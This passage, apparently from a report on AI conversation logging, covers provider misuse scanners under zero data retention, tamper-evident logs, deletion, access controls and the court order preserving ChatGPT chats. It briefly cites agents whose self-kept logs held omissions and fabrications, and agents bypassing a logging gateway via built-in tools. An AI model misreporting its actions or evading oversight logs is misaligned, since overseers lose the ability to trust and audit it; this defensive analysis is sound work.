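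OpenAI could also ask to see the conversations and treat a refusal as a reason to close the account. The managers could respond by handing over only harmless conversations. OpenAI's index might help expose this, because it should show that a record existed even if the customer can no longer produce it. A missing record is suspicious, but OpenAI still wouldn't know what it contained, and an honest company can lose files too.

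If OpenAI considers the risk severe, it can also withdraw ZDR from the company and have people read whatever its classifiers flag from then on. Its terms call this Safety Retention. OpenAI has to give notice first, so this works best against managers who continue the misuse after being notified.

The provider could also tell the police, who have powers it lacks. An alert would give the police a company to investigate, a type of offence and perhaps an approximate date. They would still need the stored conversations, which the managers would have had time to destroy. On Bedrock, the cloud company would have to contact the police, since it runs the scan and Anthropic may not know about the alert.

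A simple improvement would be to require a second recipient for the most serious alerts. A customer could name its board's audit committee, an outside law firm or, for a bank, its regulator. The recipient could insist on seeing the conversations behind an alert but wouldn't need access to everyday ones. Neither company's announcement includes such a requirement. Some customers would probably object for the same reasons they objected to retention by Anthropic, but the requirement would affect far fewer conversations.

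### How an innocent customer can contest an alert

When serious misuse is rare, an alert that gives only a category and a severity is weak evidence, and acting on it is risky. Suppose a company has 300,000 AI sessions a month, and three of them involve serious misuse. A scanner that catches all three but wrongly flags one innocent session in a thousand would also produce about 300 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred would be right. These error rates are invented, and neither company's announcement gives real ones. OpenAI could make fewer mistakes by acting only on the most severe alerts or on repeated ones.

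OpenAI says that customers can investigate its enforcement decisions using their own systems, and can choose to share information to appeal a decision or explain legitimate activity. That should be enough to resolve many false alarms. For example, a security company that tests its clients' networks could show OpenAI the contract for the test without sharing its prompts.

A law firm may have a harder time. If the conversation that would clear it contains a client's privileged papers, the firm may not be free to show them to OpenAI, even to save its account. It chose ZDR to avoid disclosing those papers. One solution would be for an independent reviewer, bound by confidentiality, to read the conversation and report only whether the alert was justified. Tetali's talk abstract, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists appeals among the challenges these designs still face. Tetali leads the OpenAI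 team that builds such infrastructure.

EFS avoids some of these disputes because the customer's own staff clear the false alarms. But a manager in a hurry might discipline the programmer because of a Safety Case without reading the conversations. The programmer would then have to answer an accusation based on criteria he hasn't seen, and the evidence that could help him belongs to his employer. The employer should read the conversations before acting on an alert and show the programmer the relevant ones.

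### Can outsiders check the scanner?

A customer's encryption key protects the stored files, but software that scans conversations needs the decrypted text. Convective notes that OpenAI's promise not to review customer content applies to its personnel, while its automated systems still process that content. A customer therefore has to trust that the software reports only what the provider says it reports.

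Tetali replies that technology can make this trust easier to verify than a written policy can. With confidential computing, the scanner runs in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator can't look into. With remote attestation, the hardware produces signed proof of which program is running there. Customers could check that proof before their keys unlock anything. The proof identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so somebody still has to inspect the code and check it again after every update. Tetali lists software updates among the challenges.

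Gogia thinks the general design is entirely workable and that verification is the difficult part. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that the technical details were not yet public. The white paper provides some of those details, but it is not an independent test, and as of September nobody had published an independent audit of either company's system.

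The companies have not disclosed their detailed alert criteria either. Some secrecy is justified, because an attacker who knew that the scanner reacts to the tenth suspicious request would stop at nine. But without error rates, an employer can't judge how far to trust an alert, or whether a month without alerts means that nobody misused the agent or that the scanner missed the misuse. Letting outside auditors test the system on known examples and publish only the results would address both concerns fairly well.

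### Whether a court can reach the logs through the provider

The law is unsettled on whether someone who sues a provider can make it produce conversations that its customers store. In US civil cases, a party generally has to hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". The provider can argue that it has no copy and that its staff can't open the files. The other side can answer that the provider's software routinely reads those files, and that OpenAI requires customers to keep them for 30 days. American courts disagree about whether control means a legal right to obtain a document or just the practical ability to get it, so the outcome for these systems could depend on which test a court applies.

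The claimant could also demand the conversations directly from the customer, but would first have to know which of the provider's many customers to ask. With Private Retention, OpenAI clearly possesses the files, so the narrower question is whether it can read them. The terms exclude the files from human review unless the law requires it, which suggests that OpenAI expects to be able to read them in that case. If the customer alone controls the key, OpenAI could obey an order to preserve the files but could not produce readable copies without the customer's help.

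## Protecting logs against alteration, leaks and new uses

When the customer stores the conversations, the clerk's employer both accuses him and holds the main evidence against him. The clerk can claim that the company's IT administrator edited the log. The administrator might be the thief, having changed the bank details himself and then written an entry that blames the clerk.

Anyone with administrator rights can alter an ordinary log file. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering from none, to logs that only accept new entries, to logs linked by cryptography, to signed logs. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any cryptographic protection or other means of detecting tampering.

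It is very hard to stop the keeper of a log from altering or destroying it, so in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) try to make any alteration detectable. They assume that the keeper is completely untrustworthy and that at least one outside auditor is honest.

### Hash chains

The hash of a text, its short fingerprint, is also called a digest. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different digest, and with a good hash function it is impractical to find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's digest covers both the entry and the digest before it:

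```
digest(n) = H( digest(n−1) + entry(n) )
```

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Suppose an administrator replaces the clerk's number in the second of these three entries with a colleague's, to protect the clerk. The digests are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Stored digest | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. clerk-0417 sends message 5 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
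| 2. ~~clerk-0417~~ clerk-0388 confirms by phone | b904 | 2fd8 |
| 3. payments-agent-07 edits supplier 3180 | 51aa | e637 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain will see that the second digest no longer matches. If the administrator replaces that digest, b904, with 2fd8, the third digest won't match instead, because it depends on the second. To hide the change, he has to recompute every later digest.

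A computer can do that in moments, so a chain held only by its keeper is weak evidence that the log is unaltered. The administrator could also delete the third entry, and the remaining two would still form a valid chain. Giving the newest digest and the number of entries to someone outside his control guards against both. If the company's accountant already has 51aa, the administrator can't produce an altered chain that ends in it. Signing the log doesn't replace this step, because a company can sign a rewritten log with the same key.

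Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these attacks on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions, and a plain chain caught the tampering at nine of them. It missed tampering with the last entry because there was no later digest to expose the change. They also tried forking the log, which means keeping two versions with the same beginning and showing each to different people. A plain chain never detected this because each version was valid by itself. They detected all ten forks when they stored digests externally.

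### Where to lodge the digest

The recipient has to be someone the keeper can't control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a company runs the second log too, everyone still has to trust the company. For purely internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. Parties who can agree on an intermediary can use a timestamping service, which signs a digest together with the time, or a public log that accepts only additions. They see a case for a public blockchain when the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust.

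The clerk and his employer probably don't need a blockchain. The company could email the digest to its outside accountant every evening and copy in a staff representative, without revealing anything about the conversations. *Mandato* (2026) notes that in the EU, a timestamp from an officially qualified service carries a legal presumption of integrity, so the clerk would have to give a court some reason to doubt the record.

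The administrator can still rewrite an entry before the evening digest is emailed. The agent changed the bank details at 10:14, so if the digest went out at 18:00, the administrator had nearly eight hours to do this. He would have had to act before anyone knew there was a problem, which is plausible only if he was involved in the fraud. More frequent digests shorten that time. Once the accountant has the digest for 2 March, nobody can alter that day's entries without risking detection when the loss comes to light on 21 May.

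### Tree-structured logs

To check one old entry in a chain, an auditor has to recompute every link between it and a digest they trust. Crosby and Wallach replace the chain with a tree, in which each digest covers the two below it:

```
          root
         /    \
       AB      CD
      /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D
```

Suppose the clerk's instruction is entry C. The employer gives the auditor that entry and two digests, D and AB. The auditor computes C's digest, combines it with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If this root matches the one the accountant holds, the entry was in the log. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries.

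Doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach could use about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present, while a chain might need 800 megabytes. An auditor can detect a fork with a similar proof, which shows whether Friday's log still contains everything in Monday's, unchanged.

The branches can also carry labels. In their banking example, each branch records the largest payment beneath it. An auditor who asks for every payment above $10,000 can safely skip a branch marked $900, and the bank can't leave out a large payment without the auditor noticing. Labels could also let a company that keeps payment records for three years and ordinary chats for 90 days prove that its latest purge removed no payment records. This works only if the software labelled each record correctly when writing it.

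These structures help only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach warn that a log keeper who knows that no one will audit a particular digest can tamper with the entries it covers. Even occasional spot checks make regular tampering very risky.

### Entries that nobody wrote

A valid chain shows that nobody changed the entries after the digest was sent outside the organization. It can't show that the entries were true, or that the agent recorded everything it did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

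Agents can also bypass a log by accident. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate computer that checks and records an agent's tool calls. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A company that installs such a gateway has to turn off the built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's, or the log will be incomplete even if nobody alters it.

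Comparing the log with a second record from a system that neither the agent nor its operators control can help detect omissions and fabrications. A change in the supplier ledger that is missing from the log suggests an omission, while a logged change that is missing from the ledger suggests a fabrication. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the same account. Zhao would record the question as undecided until another record provides the answer.

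In the payments case, the ledger can confirm the change but not the instruction. The best second record of the instruction is the clerk's phone confirmation, provided that it sits in a separate sign-in system that the administrator of the agent's log can't edit.

The clerk could also keep his own evidence. Kodathala's gateway issues a QR-code receipt for each message it accepts, containing a digest of the message and an authentication code. On average, 94 per cent of receipts could still be verified after tests that included compression, screenshots and cropping. An honest clerk could use a receipt to show that he had asked for something else. But the gateway shares the user's secret key, so a dishonest employer could create a false receipt in the clerk's name. A signature from a hardware key that only the clerk holds would be better evidence for both sides.

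### What tamper evidence costs

Computing time is not a serious obstacle. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that chained recording was 93 times slower than adding items to a plain list, but it still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured both time and storage:

| | Plain log | Chain, tree and outside digest |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
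| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Lodging digests for 100,000 events | None | $2.30 |

The $2.30 is the cost on a low-cost blockchain network, with one digest for every hundred events. The main Ethereum network would cost $6,885 under the same assumptions. For a company with 10,000 AI sessions a day and 20 events per session, the full system would take about ten seconds of computing a day, 37 gigabytes of storage a year and $1,700 a year in blockchain fees. The events in the test were small, so long conversations would need much more storage. Emailing the digests to the accountant each evening, instead of using a blockchain, would avoid the fees.

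Logs of everything an operating system does are harder to protect. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that existing loggers lost between 31 and 98 per cent of their data under heavy load. Their system, Nitro, lost almost none and performed 10 to 25 times better in stress tests. An office agent produces far fewer events, but its owner should still test the log at busy times, because an overload can leave a gap that looks like a deletion.

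### Deleting the text without breaking the chain

A chain computed over the full conversations conflicts with routine deletion. Once the company erases the clerk's message, nobody can recompute that entry's digest, and an auditor can't distinguish lawful deletion from tampering. The solution is to chain a digest of the content and store the content elsewhere:

1. The software generates a salt, which is a long random number, and computes a digest of the salt and the conversation together.
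2. It encrypts the conversation and the salt with a key used only for that record, and stores them outside the log.
3. It writes a log entry with the digest and the basic facts of the action, such as the time, account, agent and tool. The chain covers this entry.
4. When the retention period ends, the company destroys the stored conversation, the salt and the key, and adds an entry saying that it did so.

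The chain still verifies because it never included the text. Similarly, Kodathala's gateway clears the encrypted content, keeps the row and records the redaction in the chain.

Suppose the clerk's employer keeps content for 30 days and the remaining log entries for three years. On 1 April it destroys the conversation of 2 March. The company can still establish some of its case on 21 May:

| Question | What the remaining records show |
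|---|---|
| Did the agent change the bank details while acting for the clerk's account? | Yes |
| Did the clerk's phone confirm an action at 10:14:20? | Yes |
| Has anyone altered these entries? | No, if they match the accountant's digest |
| What did the clerk type? | Unknown |
| Did the agent misread him? | Unknown |
| Did the attached letter contain a planted instruction? | Unknown |

So the clerk can no longer plausibly deny that his account was involved, but he can say that he asked for something harmless and approved the confirmation without reading it. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes the same loss in general terms, noting that after erasure an auditor can check that the record is consistent but can't reconstruct the substance of the decision. The employer would be in a stronger position if its log also kept the details shown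 on the clerk's phone, such as the supplier's name and the last four digits of the new account.

Once the salt is destroyed, nobody can check a copy of the conversation from the clerk's laptop against the digest. Keeping the salt would make the check possible, but anyone who obtained it could also test guesses about what he wrote. The company could give each user the salts for their own messages. That would help an honest clerk prove that his copy is genuine, but a dishonest clerk could prevent the check by discarding his salts.

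### What deletion leaves behind

The salt is essential because people can guess short texts. An eight-digit bank account number has 100 million possible values, so a computer that tests ten million a second could check them all against an unsalted digest in ten seconds. A random 128-bit salt makes this infeasible, as long as the salt stays secret.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, deleting the key for one event doesn't make that event unreadable, because software can derive the key again from a key for the whole batch. The company has to destroy or replace the batch key. If it put the clerk's payment instruction and a colleague's question about a rash in the same batch, it couldn't destroy that key after 90 days to erase the question without losing the payment record too. Using separate batches for each retention period would solve this.

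Copies of a record or its key can also survive deletion. A backup may contain the key, an analyst may have exported the conversation to a spreadsheet, and the clerk may have emailed it to himself. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) warns that some databases used in AI systems only hide a "deleted" record, which someone with access to the storage can still reconstruct. It recommends destroying the encryption keys, but this works only if every copy of the record was encrypted and no copy of the key survives.

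The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) address a closely related problem, because blockchains are designed to keep their entries permanently. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that the guidelines generally consider unsalted digests insufficient on a public blockchain. Even salted digests and any identifiers stored with them still count as personal data. Destroying the key protects encrypted text only until someone breaks the encryption. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* quotes a similar warning from the 2025 draft, that even perfect encryption "will be overtaken by time" if the record stays forever. A company with a private log can avoid this risk by deleting the encrypted text as well as the key.

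The facts left in the log can reveal private information even without the text of the conversation. An entry showing that an employee's agent booked an appointment at a cancer clinic, for example, may reveal something about the employee's health. These entries therefore need an expiry date too. The company can delete the oldest part of a chain and keep the last digest from the deleted part, so that later entries still have a trusted starting point.

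*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that in 2022 the Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information in its logs about people's erasure requests. The log entry for a deletion should show that it happened and when, without describing the deleted data.

### Who may read the log

Encryption helps against a thief who copies the log storage, but not against one who also gets the keys. It is therefore sensible to keep the two in different systems with different administrators. The same principle applies to employees, and the clerk's employer could divide the work like this:

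| Person | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| IT administrator | Run the log storage | Decrypt conversations |
| Investigator | Search log entries and request specific conversations | Open conversations alone |
| Lawyer and head of security, acting together | Release the keys to those conversations | Edit the log |
| Outside accountant | Hold the digests and check the chain | Read conversations |

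Requiring two people to release a key makes casual snooping much harder, though it doesn't help if the two collude. It also slows urgent investigations, so the company should name a deputy for each. In a small company, the finance director and the outside accountant could release the keys instead.

Separate keys limit how much an investigator sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand and receives keys for only those three. This limit depends on cooperation, because anyone who can compel the company to hand over a batch key can read the whole batch.

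Well-structured entries also reduce the number of irrelevant records an investigator might open. In one comparison, a search of plain logs for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, of which only one was relevant. A search of structured fields returned only that one.

The log should also record who opened which conversation, when, and for which case. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for the conversations it retains from its most capable models. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they cannot suppress or modify records every access.

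Anthropic calls this log "tamper-proof". Zhao, writing about AI agents' logs, considers it impossible to establish that a log is tamper-proof, and advises buyers to ask which record the agent doesn't write. Anthropic's customers could reasonably ask a similar question about its access log. Eligible customers can receive audit logs of access to their data, so they could query any access they didn't expect. They would still depend on Anthropic to report all access.

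Investigators often need to show a conversation to others, such as the clerk's manager or an employment tribunal, but it may contain other people's private details. Blacking out those details changes the text, so it no longer matches the digest. The software can avoid this by computing a separate salted digest for each message. The employer could then disclose message 5, in which the clerk asks for the change, and only the digests of the other messages.

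This would let the employer mislead people by omission. Message 6, for example, might read "Wait, check with Hartwell first". So the clerk should be able to see the whole conversation, or have an independent person read it and confirm that the employer left out nothing important.

### Limits on purpose

People who have permission to read a log can misuse it, even if it is perfectly secure. A company that keeps prompts to investigate fraud is likely to find other uses for them. A manager might want to rank staff by how much they use the agent, find out who is looking for another job, or see who has asked about joining a union. Jenkins and colleagues warn that others with access to the same data could repurpose surveillance meant to protect people. They suggest layered audit trails and separate retention rules for routine interactions and for evidence that regulators need.

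A written policy should define the permitted uses of logs specifically enough that readers can tell when they are breaking it. Permitting only "investigating a disputed payment, a suspected security breach or a formal complaint" would rule out ranking staff by their prompts, whereas "business purposes" would allow almost anything. The policy should also specify who can approve a new use and whether that use can include conversations the company has already stored. Employees have a good argument against applying new uses to conversations they wrote under the old rules.

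The access log makes such a policy easier to enforce. If every request for a key must include a case number, someone outside the investigating team can check whether the case exists and whether the conversation is relevant to it. That reviewer could ask a manager why they opened 40 conversations under the case number for a single disputed payment. After an investigation closes, the company could also tell employees that someone read their messages, which would give them a chance to object.

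The software can check that a case number is valid, but it can't verify why the manager wants to read the messages. He might open a genuine fraud case and use it to look for union members. Storing fewer conversations would leave him less to search, which is another reason to destroy ordinary chats after 90 days, even if the company keeps its payment records for three years.

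## When a court orders deleted chats to be kept

In US civil cases, a party must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to litigation, which can be well before anyone sues. A company that routinely deletes ordinary chats after 90 days must then stop deleting the relevant ones, a step lawyers call a litigation hold.

In the payments case, the employer discovers the loss on 21 May and starts to consider suing the clerk. If it keeps logs for 90 days, the record of the clerk's instruction is due to be erased in ten days, and letting the software erase it would breach the duty to preserve it. If it kept logs for only 30 days, the record was erased before anyone expected a dispute, so the employer did nothing wrong. The clerk has to preserve any transcripts stored on his own laptop once he expects a lawsuit. A provider that isn't involved in the dispute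 usually has no duty to keep its copy until somebody serves it with a legal demand.

### Penalties for losing evidence

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them. The penalty depends on the harm and the motive:

- If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as barring the party from relying on what is left of an incomplete dataset.
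- If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may presume that the evidence was unfavourable, instruct the jury to presume it, or decide the whole case against that party.

Intent is hard to prove, but the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI, cite a 2025 appeal ruling that a party only has to show that intent was more likely than not. Under other parts of Rule 37, a judge can penalise a party for disobeying a court order without finding that the party meant to destroy anything.

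The phrase "reasonable steps" gives companies some discretion. OpenAI (2025), in a brief opposing the publishers, cites a 2024 case in which TikTok kept deleting data after two weeks. The court declined to sanction TikTok because changing the system would have cost millions of dollars and raised privacy concerns, and because TikTok had offered a sample instead.

### What a delete button promises

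OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that it permanently deletes a chat within 30 days after they delete it. It treats temporary chats, which never appear in a user's history, in much the same way. Anthropic's limit is also 30 days. Both companies keep data longer when the law requires it.

A provider can still hold a chat for up to a month after the user deletes it. If a court issues a preservation order during that month, the provider may have to keep the chat until the court lifts the order. In 2025, such an order covered the deleted chats of ChatGPT's consumer users in general.

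### The order of 13 May 2025

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles to build AI products without permission, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their journalism in its answers. OpenAI's output logs, which hold users' conversations with ChatGPT, contain the best evidence of how often this happens.

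In January 2024 The Times asked OpenAI to preserve these records. OpenAI replied in February that it would keep following its usual deletion policies, because storing every chat indefinitely would be disproportionate and infeasible. According to OpenAI, The Times never answered that letter and first objected ten months later. The publishers' 2026 motion does list an email that The Times sent OpenAI on 5 March 2024, but it doesn't describe the email's contents.

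The publishers went to court over the deletions in January 2025. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order "wholesale preservation", but she asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI hadn't told her whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that many chats had been deleted. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

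The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* lists the affected services as ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and the API for customers without a ZDR agreement. The order did not affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI had no stored content of theirs to delete, and a duty to preserve records doesn't normally oblige a company to create them. ChatGPT Enterprise and the education version were also unaffected. OpenAI maintained that it did not have "possession, custody, or control" of the Enterprise logs.

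So the order mainly affected individuals and small customers, who had relied on a delete button instead of a negotiated contract. OpenAI pointed out that The Times had been a customer since June 2023, under an agreement that barred OpenAI from storing some of the newspaper's conversations.

### The arguments over deleted chats

OpenAI's main objection was that its users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. People had given ChatGPT their household budgets, wedding vows and business plans, believing they could delete them. One business user, Spark Innovations, asked to join the case to protect its trade secrets. OpenAI compared the order to forbidding everyone with a Gmail account from deleting email because a few messages might contain copied articles. It also said full compliance would take months of engineering work.

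The comparison with Gmail is only partly fair, because OpenAI's model wrote the answers the publishers were complaining about, while Google doesn't write its users' emails. The publishers also thought OpenAI was exaggerating the burden. MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In* quotes their reply that the company already kept "tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations" in the ordinary course of business.

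OpenAI stressed the publishers' own estimate that only 0.006 per cent of the data might be relevant. But OpenAI had over 60 billion conversations, so even that share would be more than 3.6 million. It was harder to tell whether the deleted chats would add anything to the billions that OpenAI was keeping anyway. The publishers argued that people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall have a reason to delete the evidence, but OpenAI called this pure speculation.

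The district judge, Sidney Stein, sided with the publishers on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many such users there were.

A sample could have helped to answer this. OpenAI had proposed two, one of chats that it ordinarily kept and one that mixed those with chats it would ordinarily delete, but the publishers rejected the proposal. Mixing the chats was a weakness because it would have made a difference between kept and deleted chats harder to detect. Suppose that users delete a tenth of all chats, and that deleted chats are twice as likely to be relevant. With a million chats in each sample, the first would contain about 60 relevant ones and the second about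 66, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of a million deleted chats would contain about 120, which would be much stronger evidence of a difference.

The judges had a good reason to preserve the data while the parties argued, since a court can allow stored chats to be deleted later but cannot restore deleted ones. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a law firm's summary, that Wang thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. But a leak of the stored chats would also have been irreversible, and the risk grew as OpenAI stored more of them.

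The court later had OpenAI run a sampling exercise to investigate the lost evidence. The findings are blacked out in the public copy of the publishers' motion, so outsiders still can't tell whether the deleted chats were unusually relevant.

### The conflict with European law

Wang's order explicitly covered chats that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people in the EU can often make a company erase their personal data. The company may refuse if EU law or a member state's law requires it to keep the data, but an order from New York doesn't qualify by itself. But the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign law against disclosing evidence doesn't take away an American court's power to order that disclosure.

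OpenAI could have relied on the GDPR's exception for legal claims, but it would have been awkward to tell a European regulator that it needed to keep all the chats after telling the New York court in its brief that at least 99.994 per cent of them were irrelevant. In public, OpenAI avoided the issue. In November 2025, OpenAI's Dane Stuckey answered users' questions, including whether the court's demand for chats violated the GDPR. He said that the company had to follow the law and that it was challenging the demand, which did not match its privacy standards.

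The two sides eventually reached an agreement, so neither court had to decide which law took priority. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), approved on 9 October, ended the duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By then it had been storing European users' deleted chats for more than four months.

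The agreement also required OpenAI to keep saving the logs of accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains chosen by the publishers, mostly small news sites. This applied wherever the requests came from, and the list includes sites with British and Spanish addresses. Still, an order limited to named accounts is much easier to justify than one covering everybody, because the publishers had a reason to pick each account.

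OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025, updated in October) dates the remaining data to April through September 2025. The data probably starts in April because chats deleted in the month before the order still existed when it arrived.

### Twenty million chats

An order to preserve chats does not give the other side a right to read them, so the publishers had to request access separately. They first asked for 1.4 billion logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. They later reduced this to 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million. It estimated that preparing the smaller set would take about 12 weeks and the larger one about 36, according to The Decoder.

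OpenAI's expert considered 20 million chats statistically sufficient, which seems right for estimating an overall rate. The publishers also wanted to see how the rate had changed over time. If 0.006 per cent of the chats were relevant, the smaller set would contain about 1,200 of them, or 50 a month. The larger set would contain about 300 a month, enough to detect much smaller changes.

The publishers accepted the 20 million chats as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole set and offered to run searches on it instead. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing information that identified users. The publishers called OpenAI's privacy concerns "a pretext" in a letter to the judge, News Plaintiffs' *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). In Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users'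 privacy*, a Times spokesperson said that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats and a protective order would cover them.

That goes too far, because a person who describes her job, her town and her illness may be identifiable without her name. But the court's safeguards made the risk much smaller than OpenAI's public statements implied. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, who thought a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data.

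Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but Stein found the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. This reasoning suits the 20 million chats, which according to Anderson Kill excluded deleted and temporary ones. It is less convincing for deleted chats, which OpenAI would not normally have kept.

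OpenAI had already delivered the sample on 15 December, with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or about 950 per chat. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended. The publishers complained that this version still hid many of their names and web domains, which made it hard to search for their articles.

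### The sanctions motion

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the chats dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. They could therefore show how the model behaved without the filter. Wang told the two sides to agree on a method for removing identifiers, according to the order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases. She also found that OpenAI's witness had not been properly prepared to testify, but did not yet decide whether to impose sanctions.

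On 9 July the publishers filed a full sanctions motion. They allege that:

- OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats and nearly all its API logs after The Times sued, and compressed tens of billions of other chats so that nobody could search them.
- It went on deleting chats after the order of 13 May. More than a million of the chats chosen for the 20-million sample disappeared before OpenAI could deliver them, and it substituted others.
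- For two years it told the court that it couldn't search its logs for the publishers' work, although it had built tools for this and had assembled the 78 million chats, with identifiers removed, by June 2023.

If the third allegation is right, much of the dispute over deleted chats was unnecessary, because OpenAI could have searched each month's chats before deleting them and kept only those that contained the publishers' articles. OpenAI did disclose in its 2025 brief that it could run simple text searches on the most recent 30 days of chats, but it said this method couldn't handle the full range of articles.

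The publishers also overstate when they write that OpenAI "took no steps" to comply with the preservation order. In October 2025 they had signed an agreement that refers to the separate data tables OpenAI created in response to the order. OpenAI may have preserved one set of chats and carelessly lost another. Wang told the parties in February that there was "an ongoing issue" about how and whether the company had complied.

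The publishers want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20-million sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs show substantial copying. They also want the jury to be told about this and OpenAI to pay their legal costs. OpenAI argued in its 2025 brief that any sanctions for lost evidence would require proof of intent. Rule 37(e) requires that proof only for the harsher penalties, so OpenAI could lose the use of the sample even if the deletions were merely careless.

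An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The company filed its opposition in August. It called the motion an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026) and argued that the publishers had misrepresented routine practices in a large lawsuit (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). There appears to be no public ruling on the motion yet. The main question, whether training on the articles was lawful, was also undecided on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

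### Evidence against a provider and evidence against a user

The publishers wanted the logs as evidence about OpenAI, so they didn't need to know who had typed each prompt. They could use a large sample without names to estimate how often ChatGPT copied articles. An employer investigating the clerk needs one particular chat, with his name attached. A random 1 per cent sample of deleted chats would have only a 1 per cent chance of including that chat, and without identifiers the chat would be nearly useless as evidence against him.

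The case is therefore a weak argument for storing everyone's chats to hold users accountable. It created a large archive that could in principle help with that, but only as a side effect. If a dishonest clerk had used a personal ChatGPT account in the US and deleted the chat in July 2025, OpenAI would probably still have it, whereas a chat deleted in November 2025 would normally have been gone by the new year. OpenAI also told users that it would open the stored chats only to meet its legal obligations, so an employer could not get one just by asking.

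For people deciding what to tell a chatbot, the safest assumption is that deletion usually works but is not guaranteed.

### A procedure for the records manager

Suppose a company with 10,000 AI sessions a day and a 90-day retention period receives an order like Wang's. It should pause deletion the same day, because every nightly purge would destroy another 10,000 sessions. If the order lasts 136 days, as the one against OpenAI did, the company will have to store 1.36 million sessions that it would otherwise have deleted. The records manager can then work through these steps with the company's lawyers:

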